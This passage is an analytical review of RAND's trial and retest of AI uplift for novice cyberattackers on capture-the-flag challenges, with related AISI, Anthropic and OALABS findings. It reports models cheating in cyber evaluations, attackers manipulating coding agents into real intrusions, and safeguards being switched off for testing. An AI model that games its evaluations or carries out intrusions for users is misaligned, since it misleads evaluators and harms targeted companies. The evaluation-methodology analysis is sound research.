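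RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so its comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the result. Separating them would take two more tests, one with the 2025 models running in Claude Code and another with people using the 2026 models as chatbots. The first would be cheap because it needs no participants.

Using agents probably made a difference by itself, as it seems to have done in the competition Tang and colleagues studied, where the best agent set-up beat nearly every human team.

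However, a capable user could also do well with a 2025 chatbot. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes how Keane Lucas, a researcher at Anthropic, tried Claude on PicoCTF, a large competition for school and college students. He pasted the first challenge into the ordinary chat interface, and once he had downloaded one extra tool, Claude solved it instantly. Claude finished in the top 3 per cent. Anthropic's most advanced model around that time was Sonnet 3.7, which RAND also used. Anthropic also reports that Claude solved nearly half of the challenges in a multi-day Airbnb competition in under an hour, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude does simpler tasks quickly. PicoCTF is probably much easier than RAND's harder chains, and Lucas knew what to do about a missing tool. His results still suggest that RAND's participants didn't get as much out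 of the models as they could have.

### Whether novices could do the same

The title of RAND's June report says that AI agents put offensive cyber "within reach of novices", but no novices took part in the retest and it had no control group. The retest therefore measured what an agent could do when RAND's researchers operated it, rather than how much it improved novices' performance.

Those researchers kept technical hints out of their prompts, but they still had advantages over a novice. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process, which a beginner might mistake for a slow one. A novice would also have to install Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical users may find this daunting, but note that a chatbot can help. RAND's summary of the retest doesn't mention refusals, which half of the AI group had encountered in the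 trial.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. They call this a piggy-back attack, and warn that agents could do the same to real systems whose owners had only partly patched them or had not fully dealt with an earlier intrusion. Such attacks would also be harder to trace to whoever was responsible. In the retest, at least one solution did not start from a clean target, so its time and cost are too low for a fresh attack. Resetting the targets between runs would have avoided this. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model got the flag as well as whether it did.

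These objections don't refute the main argument for the title. If the agent does the work, the user's skill matters less, and anyone who can type a simple request can do what the researchers did. The trial also gives a rough baseline, because almost nobody without AI finished the harder chains, and people without AI are unlikely to have improved much since. If nearly all novices could now match the researchers' results, uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points.

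A very small trial could confirm an effect that large. If five novices with an agent all succeeded and five without AI all failed, the difference would be statistically significant (P = 0.008 on Fisher's exact test). Five successes out of ten against none out of ten would also be significant (P = 0.03).

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind. Schachner studied novices using an agent framework on CTFs, but only as a case study, and Che and colleagues gave novices AI-written code rather than an agent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) lists human studies, but none of them cover cyberattacks. The claim about novices is plausible and cheap to test, but RAND has not demonstrated it.

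### What a solved CTF can still tell evaluators

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all the tasks and scores no longer distinguish between strong models. Within months, RAND's harder chains had gone from being too difficult to measure differences between people to being too easy to measure differences between agents.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a similar trend. Some agents' published results on medium-difficulty challenges would place them comfortably in the top half of a live competition. The paper also identifies kinds of challenge that are still hard to automate, so not every CTF is saturated.

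A saturated test is especially unhelpful for judging danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers safety tests of an AI model called Beam, treats strong CTF performance as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world uplift. The 50 challenges in its test were isolated from outside networks, and the model only had to recover a planted flag. On that reasoning, it is reassuring when a model fails the test, but passing doesn't show whether the model could attack a real organisation. Once every new model passes, the test can't provide reassurance about any of them. Adding active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues want for future tests, would make the tests hard enough for capable models to fail.

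### Three readings of the May result

Few people outside RAND seem to have commented publicly on the trial. The main reinterpretation came from four of the trial's ten authors, who wrote the June report. In their view, the trial recorded what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, and agents soon surpassed that. The agents that solved the challenges were already on sale when RAND published the trial in late May.

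Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later gave organisations similar advice about risk analysis in general. According to Help Net Security, he told them in December 2026 to treat any analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But the results from RAND's control group still show what people can do without AI, and researchers could compare them with new results on the same challenges.

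A more reassuring reading is based on how few people succeeded, and doesn't depend on the uplift being insignificant. Almost none of the 78 people with AI finished a harder chain, even though nobody was defending the targets. This reading is a good description of what chatbots did for inexpert attackers in late 2025.

The trial provides little evidence about attackers who used agents, and some attackers were already using them. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* quotes Anthropic on a state-sponsored espionage operation that the company disrupted in November 2025, during RAND's trial. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code into trying to infiltrate targets around the world with little human intervention. They had a kind of tool that RAND's participants lacked, though they were not novices.

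The May result could also have been an early warning. RAND's published estimates for completing the easiest chain and for speed all favoured AI, and the estimates for novices were larger. Agents then solved all the challenges within months, so anyone who had waited for a statistically significant result would have reacted late. But the retest doesn't confirm the trial's estimates, because those describe how much chatbots helped people do the work themselves, and the agents did the work instead. The 2026 agents could still have solved the challenges even if the 2025 chatbots had given novices no help.

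Records of misuse provide some separate support for the warning. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33 per cent of cases in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic concluded that AI could now carry out steps inside a compromised network for people who did not know how to do them.

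ITPro adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. However, using a technique doesn't mean succeeding with it, and the analysis covers only people whom Anthropic caught. An actor's risk level did not correlate with whether they used Claude Code, a chat interface or direct access to the model through software, so the analysis doesn't straightforwardly support the idea that agents make attackers dangerous.

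Of the three interpretations, the evidence best supports reading the trial as a record of 2025 chatbots. The reassurance was justified for that form of AI but soon became outdated. The early warning proved broadly correct, although it lacked strong evidence at the time.

### Which recommendations the data support

Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent attackers. Patching was already good advice before the trial, and the retest strengthens the case for it. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The advice to prepare for more persistent attackers has weaker support because it relies on the "onboarding" explanation of why AI helped novices most on early questions.

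RAND wants AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The trial is only weak evidence that chatbots create new attackers, but the retest gives a stronger reason to worry about agents. Neither study measured how much AI helps defenders, so neither tested the case for continuing to develop these capabilities.

RAND believes policymakers and regulators should require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. The trial supports measuring uplift in people, but it also shows that a company could satisfy such a rule by running a small study, finding no significant uplift and reporting that. To be useful, the rule would have to specify who takes part, whether they use a chatbot or an agent, and how precise the estimate must be. It would also have to require prompt reporting, since RAND's own result took about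 four months to appear after the trial ended.

Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that cyber capability assessments routinely include studies of people working with AI. The retest complicates this, because a trial with people takes months, while the agents needed less than an hour per challenge. Evaluators could run agents first and save human trials for tasks that agents can't finish alone. They would still need some trials with novices to check that people can operate the agents.

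Another proposal is for AI developers and threat intelligence teams to build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. The trial provides no data on real misuse, so it can't show that such a database would work. But no trial can measure how many criminals use AI, and Anthropic's analysis covers only its own users.

### A real attacker and a harder test

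In June 2026, researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) reported on a low-skilled attacker who had used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, they recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with the agents, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions and left the agent to fill in the gaps.

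This is more direct evidence for the claim about novices than RAND's retest, because an inexpert person was in charge and the targets were real companies. It still doesn't provide an estimate of uplift, because nobody knows what he would have achieved without AI or how many similar people tried and failed. The logs also don't confirm that he made any money from the breaches.

UK AISI's December 2026 test had no human attacker and used a much better protected target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.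 The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and given the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as cautioning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

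AISI thought a person steering the agent could improve the results, but did not test this. It also listed barriers that real attackers would face, including the safeguards and monitoring on commercial models. Those barriers may not last, because Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable cyber capabilities during 2027.
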